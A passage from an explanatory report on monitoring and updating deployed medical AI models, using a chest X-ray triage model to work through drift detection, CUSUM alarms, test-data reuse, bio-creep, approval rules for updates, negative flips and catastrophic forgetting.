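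### When treatment prevents the predicted outcome

Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to return to hospital within a month, and 50 of them would without any intervention. Nurses arrange an early appointment for all 100, which prevents 30 readmissions, so only 20 of the flagged patients come back. The model's positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, appears to drop from 50% to 20%, although its predictions were correct and useful.

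*Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, 2019) describes how a model can seem to degrade when the treatment it prompts prevents the outcomes it predicted. The better the model and the treatment work, the faster the model seems to degrade. An engineer who saw only the outcomes after treatment might retrain the model on them and teach it that the patients were never at high risk.

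Treatment decisions can also make an inaccurate prediction look accurate. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a patient with severe lung failure after a stem cell transplant. The model predicts a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital reserves its artificial lung treatment for patients with at least a 10% chance. The patient does not get the treatment and dies, which appears to confirm the prediction, but no one knows whether the treatment would have saved the patient.

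Doctors mostly treat patients with high scores, so excluding treated patients from the calculation leaves an unusually low-risk group. An ordinary accuracy figure for that group is a poor guide to the model's accuracy in the whole population. Feng and colleagues showed in the 2022 paper that excluding treated patients can still work if the monitor compares patients with similar scores. For example, it can check whether about 20% of untreated patients with a predicted risk of 20% still have the event.

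The comparison is valid if doctors' decisions depend only on the score and other recorded facts. If unrecorded facts also influence those decisions, the comparison can still detect a change as long as that influence stays constant. Neither condition is easy to check. If doctors begin to distrust the model and rely more on their own impressions, the untreated group changes for reasons that aren't in the data.

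Trusting the model too much can delay the discovery that it has degraded. In one simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When the model then became inaccurate mainly for high-risk patients, the alarm came much later than in simulations with less trust, because so few of those patients went untreated. Greater trust caused little or no delay when the error affected low-risk patients as much as high-risk patients.

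The 2023 paper by Feng and colleagues describes weighting the patients as an alternative. If a flagged patient has a one-in-five chance of getting no follow-up appointment, each flagged patient who gets none counts five times, to stand in for the four who got one. Hospitals could set these chances by assigning appointments partly at random, or estimate them from past decisions. Weighting fails if every flagged patient gets an appointment, because there are then no untreated flagged patients to weight.

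The researchers used twelve simulated situations to compare six monitoring methods (four weighted, two unweighted) and a naive monitor that ignored the effect of treatment. The naive monitor gave the fastest alarm when risk changed for all patients, but largely because treatment had already lowered the apparent PPV as soon as the model went into use. In other situations it was among the slowest. The two unweighted methods, which checked for overconfident predictions in any subgroup, were consistently the best of the six at detecting real changes. Random assignment helped only in some cases. Because these results come from simulations of one kind of model, they are more useful for understanding what can go wrong than for choosing a method for a hospital.

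A hospital's model can change its own data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) lists a method called CB-PDD, which is designed to distinguish drift caused by the model from drift with an outside cause.

The X-ray model largely avoids the problem, because a collapsed lung stays visible in the image however soon a doctor reads it. The model's sensitivity can still look too high if doctors order CT scans mainly for patients it flags, an error statisticians call verification bias.

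### Input alarms and actual harm

Software can compare this month's image brightness, contrast or patient ages with those in the original test and raise an alarm when they differ, all without labels. Such an alarm shows that the inputs have changed, but not whether the model is making more errors, which is what the hospitals need to know.

Input alarms can go off when nothing is wrong. With 800 images a month, a change in average brightness of a tenth of a standard deviation is 2.8 standard errors, which is significant in most statistical tests, but the model's error may not change. In the experiments by Vela and colleagues, some models kept almost the same error for several years despite a downward drift in hospital traffic or large seasonal changes in the weather. The arrival of COVID-19 in the Ontario chest X-ray study was a similar case.

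Checks on the input images can also miss harmful changes. Suppose a software update blurs the thin line that marks a collapsed lung in ten images out of 800. Average brightness would hardly change, but if the model missed all ten, its sensitivity would fall from 90% to about 68%. A concept shift can occur without any change in the images.

One of Vela's comparisons shows that measuring the inputs better would not solve this. On the same dataset, with the same training and test periods, a neural network began to fail after a year of accurate predictions, while a ridge regression, a simple linear model, remained accurate. An alarm based only on the data would have given the same result for both models and been wrong about one of them.

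Checks on whether the data arrive properly seem more promising. In Kopanitsa's four systems, a rise in missing inputs was associated with worse calibration in all four, and late data in three. Changes in patient demographics had almost no relationship with calibration. The missing inputs were often recent vital signs and laboratory results that staff had not yet entered. Missing inputs could plausibly worsen calibration, since a model can't use results it doesn't have, but the study shows only an association. A fault in a supplier's serving software could cause the same symptoms.

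Engineers who monitor machines have not solved the problem either. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) reviews computer models that stay synchronised with physical equipment. It identifies drift detection with sensors that show only part of the system as a subject for future research.

### Detection times for the X-ray model

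Only labelled cases can show that sensitivity has fallen. To find out how many it takes, the network can reuse the formula from the original test, now with p0 as the healthy sensitivity of 90% and p1 as the reduced one. It again accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall. For a fall to 80%:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.80 × 0.20)) / 0.10]² ≈ 69

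For a fall to 85%, the denominator is 0.05 and the required sample is about 253 positives. At 40 positives a month, the larger fall takes under two months to detect and the smaller one over six. The two-month label delay brings the totals to nearly four months and more than eight.

The larger fall causes four extra missed flags a month, or about 15 before anyone notices it. The smaller fall causes only two a month but does no less harm, because it goes unnoticed for much longer and causes about 17 in all.

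These figures are optimistic because they assume that the network starts counting on the day sensitivity falls and checks the result only once. In practice nobody knows the date, so staff would check every month. If each check had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a model that had not degraded would set off at least one in 46% of years. Keeping that risk to 5% over twelve checks requires a stricter test each time. Detecting a fall in sensitivity to 80% would then require about 128 positives instead of 69, and collecting them would take more than three months.

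### The CUSUM rule

Factories have long had to detect a change in a process without knowing when it began. Many use the CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, a rule that E. S. Page published in 1954:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

The alarm goes off when S_t exceeds a limit h.

For the X-ray model, x_t can be the number of positive cases the model missed in month t. A healthy model misses four a month on average, and one with a sensitivity of 80% misses eight, so the network sets the allowance k halfway between, at six. Each month staff add the misses to the running total and subtract six. If the result is negative, they reset the total to zero, so that a good year does not build up credit that could hide a later decline. With h set at 4, five months might look like this:

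| Month | Missed cases, x_t | x_t − 6 | S_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | +2 | 2 |
| 4 | 7 | +1 | 3 |
| 5 | 8 | +2 | 5 (alarm) |

None of these months would be alarming alone, because a model that hasn't degraded still misses eight or more cases in a month about once every two years. But the last three months together have 23 misses in 120 cases, a sensitivity of 81%, and the CUSUM responds to the accumulated misses. A single month with 11 misses would also trigger it immediately.

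The limit h sets the network's trade-off between detection speed and false alarms. The next table gives the average waiting times for h = 4, assuming exactly 40 positives a month and a total that starts at zero.

| True sensitivity | Average time to an alarm | With the label delay |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (false alarm) | 24 years | 24 years |
| 85% | 10 months | 12 months |
| 80% | 3 months | 5 months |

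Over five years, a healthy model has about a one-in-five chance of setting off a false alarm, which most hospitals could probably accept. The ten months needed to detect a fall to 85% are harder to accept. A lower k or h would shorten the wait but cause more false alarms. If the number of positives varies, staff should subtract 15% of that month's positives instead of a fixed six, or a busy winter will look like a failing model.

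### A monitoring procedure

Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) report in *State of the AI* that the Mayo Clinic has put 17 of its own radiology algorithms into use since 2019, and note that others have published little about their practical experience of monitoring. The X-ray network could begin with four checks.

| Check | What triggers action | Who acts first |
|---|---|---|
| Every image: scanner, software version, missing data | Anything outside the tested configuration | Imaging staff send the image to the ordinary queue |
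| Every month: number of flags | Fewer than 83 or more than 141 | The radiology lead looks for a cause that week |
| Every month: missed positives | CUSUM above 4 | The radiology lead and the maker investigate together |
| Every month: misses by hospital and scanner | A separate limit for each group | The radiologist responsible for that site |

The first check requires few resources and catches problems before they affect a patient. For example, it would detect a new version of the image-sharpening software on the first day, two months before any label could.

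The monthly count of flags reveals large faults, such as a broken threshold, at once. A model that is working properly flags about 112 images a month, 36 correctly and 76 falsely, and the limits allow for three standard deviations of chance variation in either direction. A fall in sensitivity to 80% would go unnoticed because it would reduce the count by only four. The severe winter from the earlier example would produce 144 flags and trigger an alarm even if the model were working properly, so someone has to look at the images before concluding anything.

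The network cares most about missed positives, which the CUSUM can track using only the confirmed cases. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* also recommends watching the PPV, which would show whether false positives were crowding the urgent queue. Separate limits for hospitals and scanners must be looser than the overall one, because a dozen monitors have more chances of raising a false alarm than one does.

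Before the model goes into use, the network should write down the limits and what happens when a result crosses them. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends a warning threshold, a stop threshold, and temporary suspension when safety is at risk. The gap between the two thresholds must suit the amount of data. In a sepsis experiment with *AEGIS*, a system for overseeing medical models that change, sensitivity below 66% triggered clinical review and sensitivity below 65% triggered rejection. With 40 positive cases a month, that one-point gap would be less than half a patient.

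One named doctor should have the authority to switch the model off without waiting for a committee or the maker. Switching off the X-ray network is fairly safe, because every image returns to the ordinary queue and a radiologist still reads it. But urgent patients lose their priority, so acting on a false alarm can harm them.

*PRIME 2.0* advises finding the precise cause of the degradation before attempting any repair, and *High Time for Pathology AI* treats retraining as one option after that, not as an automatic response. If a technician changed a setting on one scanner, changing it back solves the problem. If a new scanner lowers every score, a different threshold for its images may be enough, once the maker has tested it on labelled images from that scanner. Retraining is appropriate when the model has to learn something new, such as the appearance of an unfamiliar disease, but the retrained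 version then needs its own test.

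## How much testing each new version needs

Suppose the maker of the X-ray model retrains it every month and gives each version the full test, which requires 283 new positive cases. Twelve versions would need 3,396 positive cases a year, but the network sees 480. At that rate the maker could test a new version only every seven months, and no positive images from those months would be left for training.

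The maker therefore has to get more information from each labelled case. There are several ways to do this, but each can let a worse model into use if the maker gets the statistics wrong.

### Reusing the test images

Testing every version on the same 283 positives avoids collecting new cases, but it tends to overstate the sensitivity of the version that scores best. Suppose the engineers train 20 candidates that all have a true sensitivity of 90% and make independent errors. Each candidate's score on the 283 cases varies by chance around 90%, with a standard deviation of √(0.90 × 0.10 / 283), or about 1.8 percentage points. The highest of the 20 scores will on average be almost 1.9 standard deviations above 90%, or about 93%, but the candidate with that score will catch only 90% of positives among new patients, like the others. If all 20 candidates instead had a true sensitivity of exactly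 85%, the minimum, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed the test.

In practice, candidates trained on mostly the same images tend to miss the same cases. Their scores rise and fall together, so the highest score overstates that candidate's performance by less. With a correlation of 0.75 between scores, the overstatement would be roughly half as large as with uncorrelated scores.

Reusing test data can be much riskier when engineers use each result to decide what to try next. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who had 100 test cases and a starting model that was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer tried 50 changes and was told only whether each one passed. When a change passed, the developer pushed further in the same direction. An ordinary test with a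 10% error rate approved at least one worse model in 75% of the runs. Judging by the test results, the AUROC had improved by at least 0.02 by the end, but on average it had actually fallen by 0.025.

Reuse is tempting in medicine because good labelled data are scarce, as the FDA researcher Alexej Gossmann explains in Borfitz's *Working Out The Riddles Of Adaptive Machine Learning* (2019), a report on a conference talk.

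### Hiding the test images

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a way to reuse test data safely by limiting what engineers learn from it. The engineers have full access to the training images, but only a program called Thresholdout has access to the test images. When they submit a candidate, the program compares the candidate's average scores on the two sets. If the scores differ by less than a threshold, such as one percentage point, the program returns the training score, so the engineers learn only that the candidate has not overfitted. If the scores differ by more, the program returns the test score with a small random error added. After returning a fixed number of these noisy test scores, it stops answering. The program also adds random noise to the threshold so that the engineers can't find it by trial and error.

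The method can answer a huge number of questions, as long as few of them draw on the budget, but the proof requires a very large test set. If the X-ray maker wanted twelve answers that were all within five points of the truth, with 95% confidence, the theorem would require about 4.2 million positive cases, even with a budget of one. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the method may work well with far less data. According to Borfitz, Gossmann found a much narrower gap between reported and true performance with Thresholdout than with unrestricted reuse. But a hospital with a few hundred positive cases would have to rely on experiments like his, because the theorem wouldn't cover it.

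A simpler approach is to tell the engineers only whether a version passed, and to make the test set large enough for the number of versions. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, built a system that calculates the size. Let H be the number of versions, ε the error allowed in each estimate, and r the accepted risk that any estimate is off by more than ε. The number of labelled cases is:

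n = ln(H/r) / (2ε²), if the engineers never see the results

n = ln(2^H/r) / (2ε²), if they learn after each test whether the version passed

The second formula contains 2^H because H pass-or-fail results can occur in 2^H different sequences. Each sequence could lead the engineers to build a different model, and the guarantee has to hold for all of them. For twelve versions of the X-ray model, with ε and r both 0.05, the first formula gives 1,097 positive cases, or 27 months of data, and the second gives 2,263, or nearly five years. In either case, one set would serve for all twelve versions.

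As a compromise, the system also lets the maker replace the test set as soon as a version passes. The smaller number is then enough even though the engineers see the results, because every earlier result on the current set must have been a fail, so only one sequence is possible. Once a set is replaced, the engineers can use it for development.

Making estimates more precise requires far more additional test cases than adding versions does. Renggli and colleagues calculate that, if engineers see the results, testing 32 versions with a 0.01% risk of error requires 6,279 cases for estimates within five percentage points and 156,956 for estimates within one point.

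### Twelve chances to pass

Using new test images for every version solves the overfitting problem, but a maker that submits many versions is still more likely to have one pass by chance. A model with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% has a 5% chance of passing the original test. If the maker submits twelve such versions in a year, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

A *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% among the twelve tests, which leaves about 0.42% for each. This raises z_a in the sample-size formula for a single test from 1.645 to 2.638, so each version needs 571 positive cases instead of 283.

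The correction remains valid when the tests share data, so the engineers can reuse the same cases. If they see no results, one set of 571 cases is enough for all twelve versions. If they learn whether each version passed, they could end up running any of 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 different tests. Dividing the 5% among all of these raises the number of cases needed to about 1,240.

| How the maker tests twelve versions | Positive cases | Time to collect them |
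|---|---|---|
| New cases each time, no correction | 3,396 | 7 years |
| New cases each time, with correction | 6,852 | 14 years |
| One set, results hidden from engineers | 571 | 14 months |
| One set, engineers told pass or fail | about 1,240 | 31 months |

(The formulas in ease.ml/ci give larger numbers for the last two rows, partly because they ignore the fact that scores near 90% vary less than scores near 50%.)

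Dividing the error allowance equally among 4,095 tests wastes most of it, because the maker will run only twelve. Feng and colleagues instead recycle the allowance by giving a passing version's share to the next tests. This is legitimate because the allowance limits the chance of approving even one bad version. If the version that passed was good, no error has occurred and its share is still available. If it was bad, the error has already occurred, and later tests cannot change whether there has been at least one.

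The researchers saved more by accounting for the similarity between successive versions. In one of their methods, the developer specifies in advance exactly how a hypothetical series of updates would be trained, and real updates are easier to approve the more closely they match that series. In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 proposed updates, most of them real improvements, the plain Bonferroni correction approved two updates on average, recycling alone approved 4.5, and the method with the hypothetical series approved 5.5. The final AUROC was about 0.80 with the best method and 0.75 with Bonferroni. The methods ranked in the same order on intensive-care data, where the models predicted low blood pressure, but the differences were smaller.

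### Bio-creep

So far, the maker has had to show that each version's sensitivity is above 85%. A maker might prefer to show that the new version is about as good as the one already in use. This requires a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest acceptable loss of performance.

Suppose the margin is two points and the maker compares each version with its predecessor. The first update could lower sensitivity from 90% to 88% and still be acceptable. The second could lower it to 86%, and the third to 84%, which is below the network's minimum. After five updates, sensitivity could be 80%, although every version was within two points of the one before. Statisticians who study drug trials call this gradual decline *bio-creep*. If the maker instead compares every version with the original model, no acceptable version can have a sensitivity below 88%.

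In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated several rules for approving updates to a classifier. An update was acceptable if it was no more than five points worse in either sensitivity or specificity and better in at least one of them. In one simulation, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one update to the next. In another, the proposals improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The table shows the average sensitivity of the model in use at the end.

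| What the rule compares each update with | Gradual decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no updates allowed) | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| The latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| All approved versions, with an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update with the latest version allowed bio-creep in the first simulation, where the rule approved about nine bad updates in a row. Comparing with the original prevented this, but in the second simulation it allowed the model to lose much of what it had gained. Once a model has improved by ten points, an update that loses most of that gain will still pass a test against the original. Only the comparison with all approved versions did well in both simulations.

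Under that rule, a program tests a new version against the oldest approved version first, then the next oldest, and stops as soon as the new version fails a test. The error budget limits the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 consecutive periods to 0.2. Each round of tests uses part of the budget, and that part becomes available again when the round is more than 15 periods old.

The strict rule delays good updates. In a simulation where a model kept improving as it trained on more data, sensitivity averaged 82.5% over the whole run under the strict rule and 92.2% under a rule that approved every update. Under both rules, it ended at about 95%. A maker whose updates nearly always help would lose a lot by waiting, but the maker can't know that in advance.

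A more serious limitation is that the error guarantee assumes a stable population. When Feng and colleagues varied which of two versions was better over time, the strict rule averaged a sensitivity of 69%, slightly worse than the 71% from never updating at all. This limitation matters in hospitals because drift is one of the main reasons to update a model. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) studies approval rules for shifting data. The 2019 paper suggests that human experts could carry out a full analysis every couple of years and an automatic rule could handle updates in between.

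### An error budget that never runs out

A budget that resets every 15 periods does not limit the total number of bad approvals over a product's lifetime. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) proposes continual validation, a method that does set a lifetime limit, however many updates there are. It is designed to limit false yes answers from software agents that analyse data to reach yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a drug product is equivalent to a reference product.

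For each update, a program freezes the new version, simulates new datasets in which the correct answer is no, and counts how often the version returns yes. The version goes into use only if the upper confidence bound on this error rate is at most 4.52%, below the 5% target, in every simulated scenario. The program also runs a fixed reference analysis on the same data, so that small losses can't accumulate from one version to the next.

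The lifetime risk of approving a bad version is 0.5%. Most of it is divided among the updates, with update r getting a share proportional to 1/r². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, dividing each 1/r² by π²/6 keeps the shares from adding up to more than the total.

The researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, propose ten updates in each of 20 runs. For the drug-equivalence agent, error rates reached 9.8% without validation and at most 4.5% with it. The validated agent kept 82% of the statistical power that an ideal selection of updates would have achieved. In a second example, an agent that decided whether to launch new features in a shopping app, error rates reached 18.3% without validation and at most 4.4% with it. Testing every update on one fixed set of simulated studies, by contrast, let through versions above the 5% target in 20% of the drug-equivalence runs. (Anthropic,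 which makes Claude, partly funded the research.)

The guarantee covers only the kinds of data the program simulates. The error rate stayed within 5% in at least 666 of 690 other drug-study scenarios and reached 5.8% in the worst.

The hospital network could also give each update a smaller share of the lifetime risk than the one before, but it can't simulate patients as easily. With a lifetime risk of 5%, the first update of the X-ray model would need about 340 new positive cases. The twelfth would need about 914, which is almost two years of data.

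### Testing both versions on the same patients

A difficult batch of test images lowers any model's score. If the maker tests the old and new versions on different batches, part of the difference between their scores comes from the images. Testing both versions on the same images mostly removes this effect.

For each positive case, the maker records +1 if only the new version flags it, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 if they agree. The average of these numbers is the difference in sensitivity. The share of cases that are not 0 is the *disagreement rate*, d. If the versions are equally good, the average is 0 and the variance is d, so the standard error over n cases is √(d/n). To detect a loss as large as the margin δ, the maker needs δ = (z_a + z_b)√(d/n), which gives:

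n ≈ (z_a + z_b)² d / δ²

With an error rate of 5%, a power of 80%, a disagreement rate of 4% and a margin of five points:

n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.04 / 0.05² ≈ 99

The network gets 99 positive cases in two and a half months. If the maker tests each version on separate patients, d is replaced by 2 × 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.18, and the maker needs about 446 positive cases per version, or 892 in total.

| Disagreement rate | Positive cases for a five-point margin |
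|---|---|
| 2% | 50 |
| 4% | 99 |
| 10% | 248 |
| 18% (errors unrelated) | 446 |

Small changes therefore need less testing than large ones. If the maker retrains a model on a few hundred extra images, starting from the old parameters, the new version may give different results from its predecessor on very few cases. A new network design may give different results on many, even if its overall sensitivity is the same.

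The figure of 99 is somewhat optimistic. It rests on about four disagreements, too few for the bell-curve approximation to be accurate. It also assumes that the two versions disagree on 4% of cases, but a new version that was five points worse would have to disagree with the old one on at least 5%. If a bad version gets 2% of cases right that the old one got wrong, and gets 7% wrong that the old one got right, the requirement rises to about 172 positives. The network could then test between two and three updates a year on new patients, which is still far better than the unpaired comparison.

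The margin matters even more than the disagreement rate, because the formula squares it. At the same disagreement rate, a two-point margin takes 619 positives, or more than 15 months of data. The maker can collect enough cases for a five-point margin, but five updates that each lost five points would bring sensitivity down to 65%. Testing with that margin is therefore safe only if the maker compares every version with a fixed reference. If the original model's sensitivity really is 90%, a five-point margin against it leaves 85%, exactly the network's minimum. The test needs more cases over time, because each update tends to increase the disagreement with the original. Once disagreement reaches 10%, the test takes 248 cases instead of 99.

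Pairing can reduce the number of labels needed as well as the number of patients. Renggli and colleagues point out that engineers can measure how often two versions disagree without knowing the right answers. They then need labels only for the cases where the versions disagree, since the others can't affect the difference in how many each gets right. If the two X-ray models disagree on 32 of 800 images, a panel of radiologists could label those 32 to find out which version caught more urgent cases. To express the result in points of sensitivity, they would still need to know roughly how many urgent cases there were in total.

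Renggli and colleagues applied the idea to eight successive models that one team entered in a competition to detect emotions in messages. A standard formula would have required 44,268 labelled messages to judge whether each model was at least two points better than the last. Successive models disagreed on at most 10% of messages, so the 5,509 available were enough.

### When the model and the test data both change

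A maker who collects new test images for each version has another problem. If the score goes up, the model may have improved, or the new images may be easier. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, a paper by FDA researchers, separate these effects with three measurements. Let S(M|D) be the score of model M on test set D, with "old" and "new" for the previous and current versions of each:

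learning = S(new model | new data) − S(old model | new data)

potential = S(old model | old data) − S(old model | new data)

Learning is how much the update improves the model, and potential is how much worse the old model does on the new data. The change in the reported score is learning minus potential.

Suppose the old X-ray model had a sensitivity of 90% on last year's images and has 84% on this year's, which include a new scanner. The updated model has 89% on this year's images. Potential is six points (90% minus 84%) and learning is five (89% minus 84%), so the update recovered most of the sensitivity lost with the new scanner. A report that gave only the 90% and 89% figures would make the update look harmful.

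The third measurement, *retention*, is the new model's average score on all earlier test sets, with more weight given to recent ones. In the paper's version, each set has about 61% of the weight of the set that came after it. With only one earlier set, retention is the score on that set. If the updated X-ray model had a sensitivity of only 82% on last year's images, it would be losing its ability to read images from the older scanners, perhaps through catastrophic forgetting. That would matter only if the hospitals still used those scanners.

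Burgon and colleagues tried the measurements on X-ray images, defining populations by image source and type of X-ray equipment. Each test set had 300 patients, half of them with the disease, and they repeated every experiment 25 times. When one population gradually replaced another, learning closely followed potential and the score stayed roughly level. When the researchers froze all but the last layer of the network, retention stayed fairly stable, but the model could not adapt enough, so learning never reached potential and the score declined.

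In a third experiment, with two successive population changes, the model scored highest at the step with the lowest potential. The images had become easier, so a developer looking only at the score would have given the model too much credit.

These shifts were planned and the data were balanced, so a real network would get noisier results. Learning compares two models on the same patients, which reduces its standard error. With 100 positive cases and a disagreement rate of 4%, that error is about two percentage points. Potential compares different patients, so its standard error is larger, at about four points with 100 positive cases in each set. In the example above, the network could be fairly confident that the update helped, but much less sure that the new scanner had lowered sensitivity by six points.

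### Rare failures and the evidence from earlier versions

None of these methods helps much with very rare failures. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. The US death rate was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is lower. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years.

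The calculation assumes that every mile tests the same system. If the software changes, the new version has its own failure rate, and miles driven by earlier versions don't measure it. With monthly updates, each version would drive 1.8 million miles, less than 1% of the distance required. The fleet could finish its 275 million miles without a death, and there would still be no statistical proof that the version on the road met the standard.

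Earlier evidence carries over directly for any failure the update could not have affected. For example, if the queue software matches flags to patients and the maker changes only the model's parameters, the 30,000 images checked for flags on the wrong patient still count towards that risk, but not towards the risk that the model misses a collapsed lung, which depends on the parameters.

The maker can also run the new version on old inputs. An X-ray is the same image whichever model processes it, so the maker can test a new version on a stored archive in a few hours. Recorded drives are less useful for testing a self-driving car. If the new version brakes earlier than the old one did, the other drivers would have reacted differently, so the recording doesn't show what would have happened next.

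Where neither approach works, a Bayesian argument may carry over part of the evidence to the new version. Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2021), formalise the common practice of using a system on a small scale at first and expanding its use if nothing goes wrong. The argument needs a starting probability that the system is safe, which must be based on other evidence.

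In a simple case, the engineers are 90% sure that an update introduced no dangerous fault, but they have no idea how often a fault would cause an accident if there is one. Before the new version has driven any miles, the chance of an accident in its first million could be as high as 10%. After a million miles without an accident, the chance of one in the next million is at most 2.6%, however often the fault causes accidents, because a frequent fault would probably have caused one already and a rare fault probably wouldn't cause one soon. After ten million miles without an accident, the chance of one in the next million is at most 0.4%.

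This claim is much weaker than Kalra and Paddock's because it covers only the next stretch of driving, but supporting it takes millions of miles instead of hundreds of millions. It depends heavily on the 90%. The old version's record can support that figure if the update is small, the two versions behave almost identically on a large archive, and the cars still drive in the same conditions. The record offers little support if the maker has replaced the whole network. Engineers tend to be confident in their own updates, so a maker with a long release history should check the figure against that history. If two of the last twenty updates contained a serious fault, 90% is a reasonable starting point for the next one, but 99% is too high.

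## What an update can break, and how to release one

A new version of the X-ray model can pass its test and still do harm in use. It may miss patients the old version would have flagged, and it may not suit the alarm settings and working habits that the hospitals built around the old version.

### Cases that flip from right to wrong

In an ordinary month the X-ray model is right about 720 of 800 images, or 90%. It flags 36 of the 40 urgent images and correctly leaves 684 of the other 760 unflagged. Suppose a new version is right about 736 images, or 92%, but gets 24 wrong that the old version got right. Each of those 24 is a *negative flip*, and together they make up 3% of all images. To finish 16 ahead, the new version must also have corrected 40 of the old version's mistakes, which are positive flips:

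change in accuracy = positive flips − negative flips = 5% − 3% = 2 percentage points

The new version makes 64 mistakes, and anywhere from none to all of them could be negative flips. The two accuracy figures alone are not enough to determine the number.

The effect of an update also depends on which images flip. If four of the 24 negative flips are urgent images, and all 40 corrections remove false alarms, the new version flags only 32 of the 40 urgent images. Sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, well below the network's minimum, even though accuracy rises.

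Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured flips in four families of openly available language models. The table covers two of their six tests, MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exam questions) and GSM8K (maths word problems). The flip rate is the share of the old model's right answers that the new model got wrong.

| Update | Exam questions: accuracy change, in points | Flip rate | Maths problems: accuracy change, in points | Flip rate |
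|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.1 | 29.3% | +3.1 | 2.6% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 29.1% | +4.8 | 8.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +1.8 | 28.3% | +12.7 | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | +8.2 | 27.4% | +9.2 | 4.2% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 24.7% | +35.6 | 4.9% |

On the exam questions, every update broke at least about a quarter of the old model's right answers, whether accuracy rose by 14 points or fell slightly. These rates are higher than the 3% in the X-ray example partly because they exclude questions the old model got wrong. Qwen's update broke 365 right answers, which is 29.3% of the 1,245 questions the old model got right but 12.2% of all 3,000 questions.

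The old versions got only 28% to 42% of the exam questions right, so some of their right answers were probably close to guesses, which retraining could easily overturn. Consistent with this, the flips on exam questions were concentrated where the old model had been unsure. That pattern was weaker in maths and weaker still in programming, where an update could break answers that the old model had given confidently. The models had only seven to nine billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

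One possible remedy is to keep the old version running for the cases most likely to flip. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model, but this also lost some of the new model's corrections. In three trials that chose the questions by comparing the two versions' outputs, accuracy fell by 0.3 points in one, stayed level in another and rose by 1.8 points in the third. The third used only 164 programming problems, and the researchers picked the best signal for choosing questions after seeing the results.

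According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), negative flips are most likely when an update adds new categories, for example if the X-ray model began to report misplaced tubes as well as urgent findings. Flips can also occur when the model stays the same. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures them in products where a search component finds documents for a language model and the developer replaces only the search component.

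### Forgetting

Training reduces errors on the training images by adjusting parameters that the network uses for all images. If the training images all come from a new scanner, training does nothing to prevent those adjustments from worsening results on images from older scanners. This effect is called catastrophic forgetting, and a result averaged across all scanners can hide it.

Suppose a fifth of the images come from the new scanner, and the old version of the model finds 60% of urgent cases on that scanner and 90% on the older ones. The maker retrains the model only on images from the new scanner. Sensitivity rises to 95% on the new scanner but falls to 84% on the older ones.

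| Scanner | Urgent cases a month | Missed by the old version | Missed by the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older types | 32 | 3.2 | 5.1 |
| New type | 8 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| All | 40 | 6.4 | 5.5 |

Overall sensitivity rises from 84% to 86%, back above the network's minimum, but the network is now 60% more likely to miss patients scanned on the older scanners. The maker could have reduced the damage by mixing older images into the training set, and would have noticed it by testing each type of scanner separately.

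Researchers disagree about whether forgetting can be predicted from how much an update changes a model's outputs. Sheng and Lu cite two papers from 2025. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues found that a standard measure of the change in output probabilities was a strong and consistent predictor, while Howard Chen and colleagues found it limited and inconsistent.

### Alarm thresholds and working habits

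Retraining can shift the X-ray model's scores without changing how it ranks the images, as an update to the scanner software can. If 15% of non-urgent images crossed the threshold instead of 10%, the model would raise 150 flags a month instead of 112. That would exceed the upper limit of 141 and set off the network's monthly alarm, and the extra false alarms would take the radiologist's attention away from urgent patients. The maker should therefore use tuning images to choose a threshold for each new version, then test the version and threshold together.

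Other software may also depend on the scores. If a hospital's software compares a patient's March score with her June score, a model update between the two could look like a change in her lungs. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in deployed systems with millions of users. Code that processed a model's outputs often relied on them having a particular distribution. Systems that used stored outputs had to run the old version alongside the new one until the new one had processed enough data, which delayed urgent security fixes.

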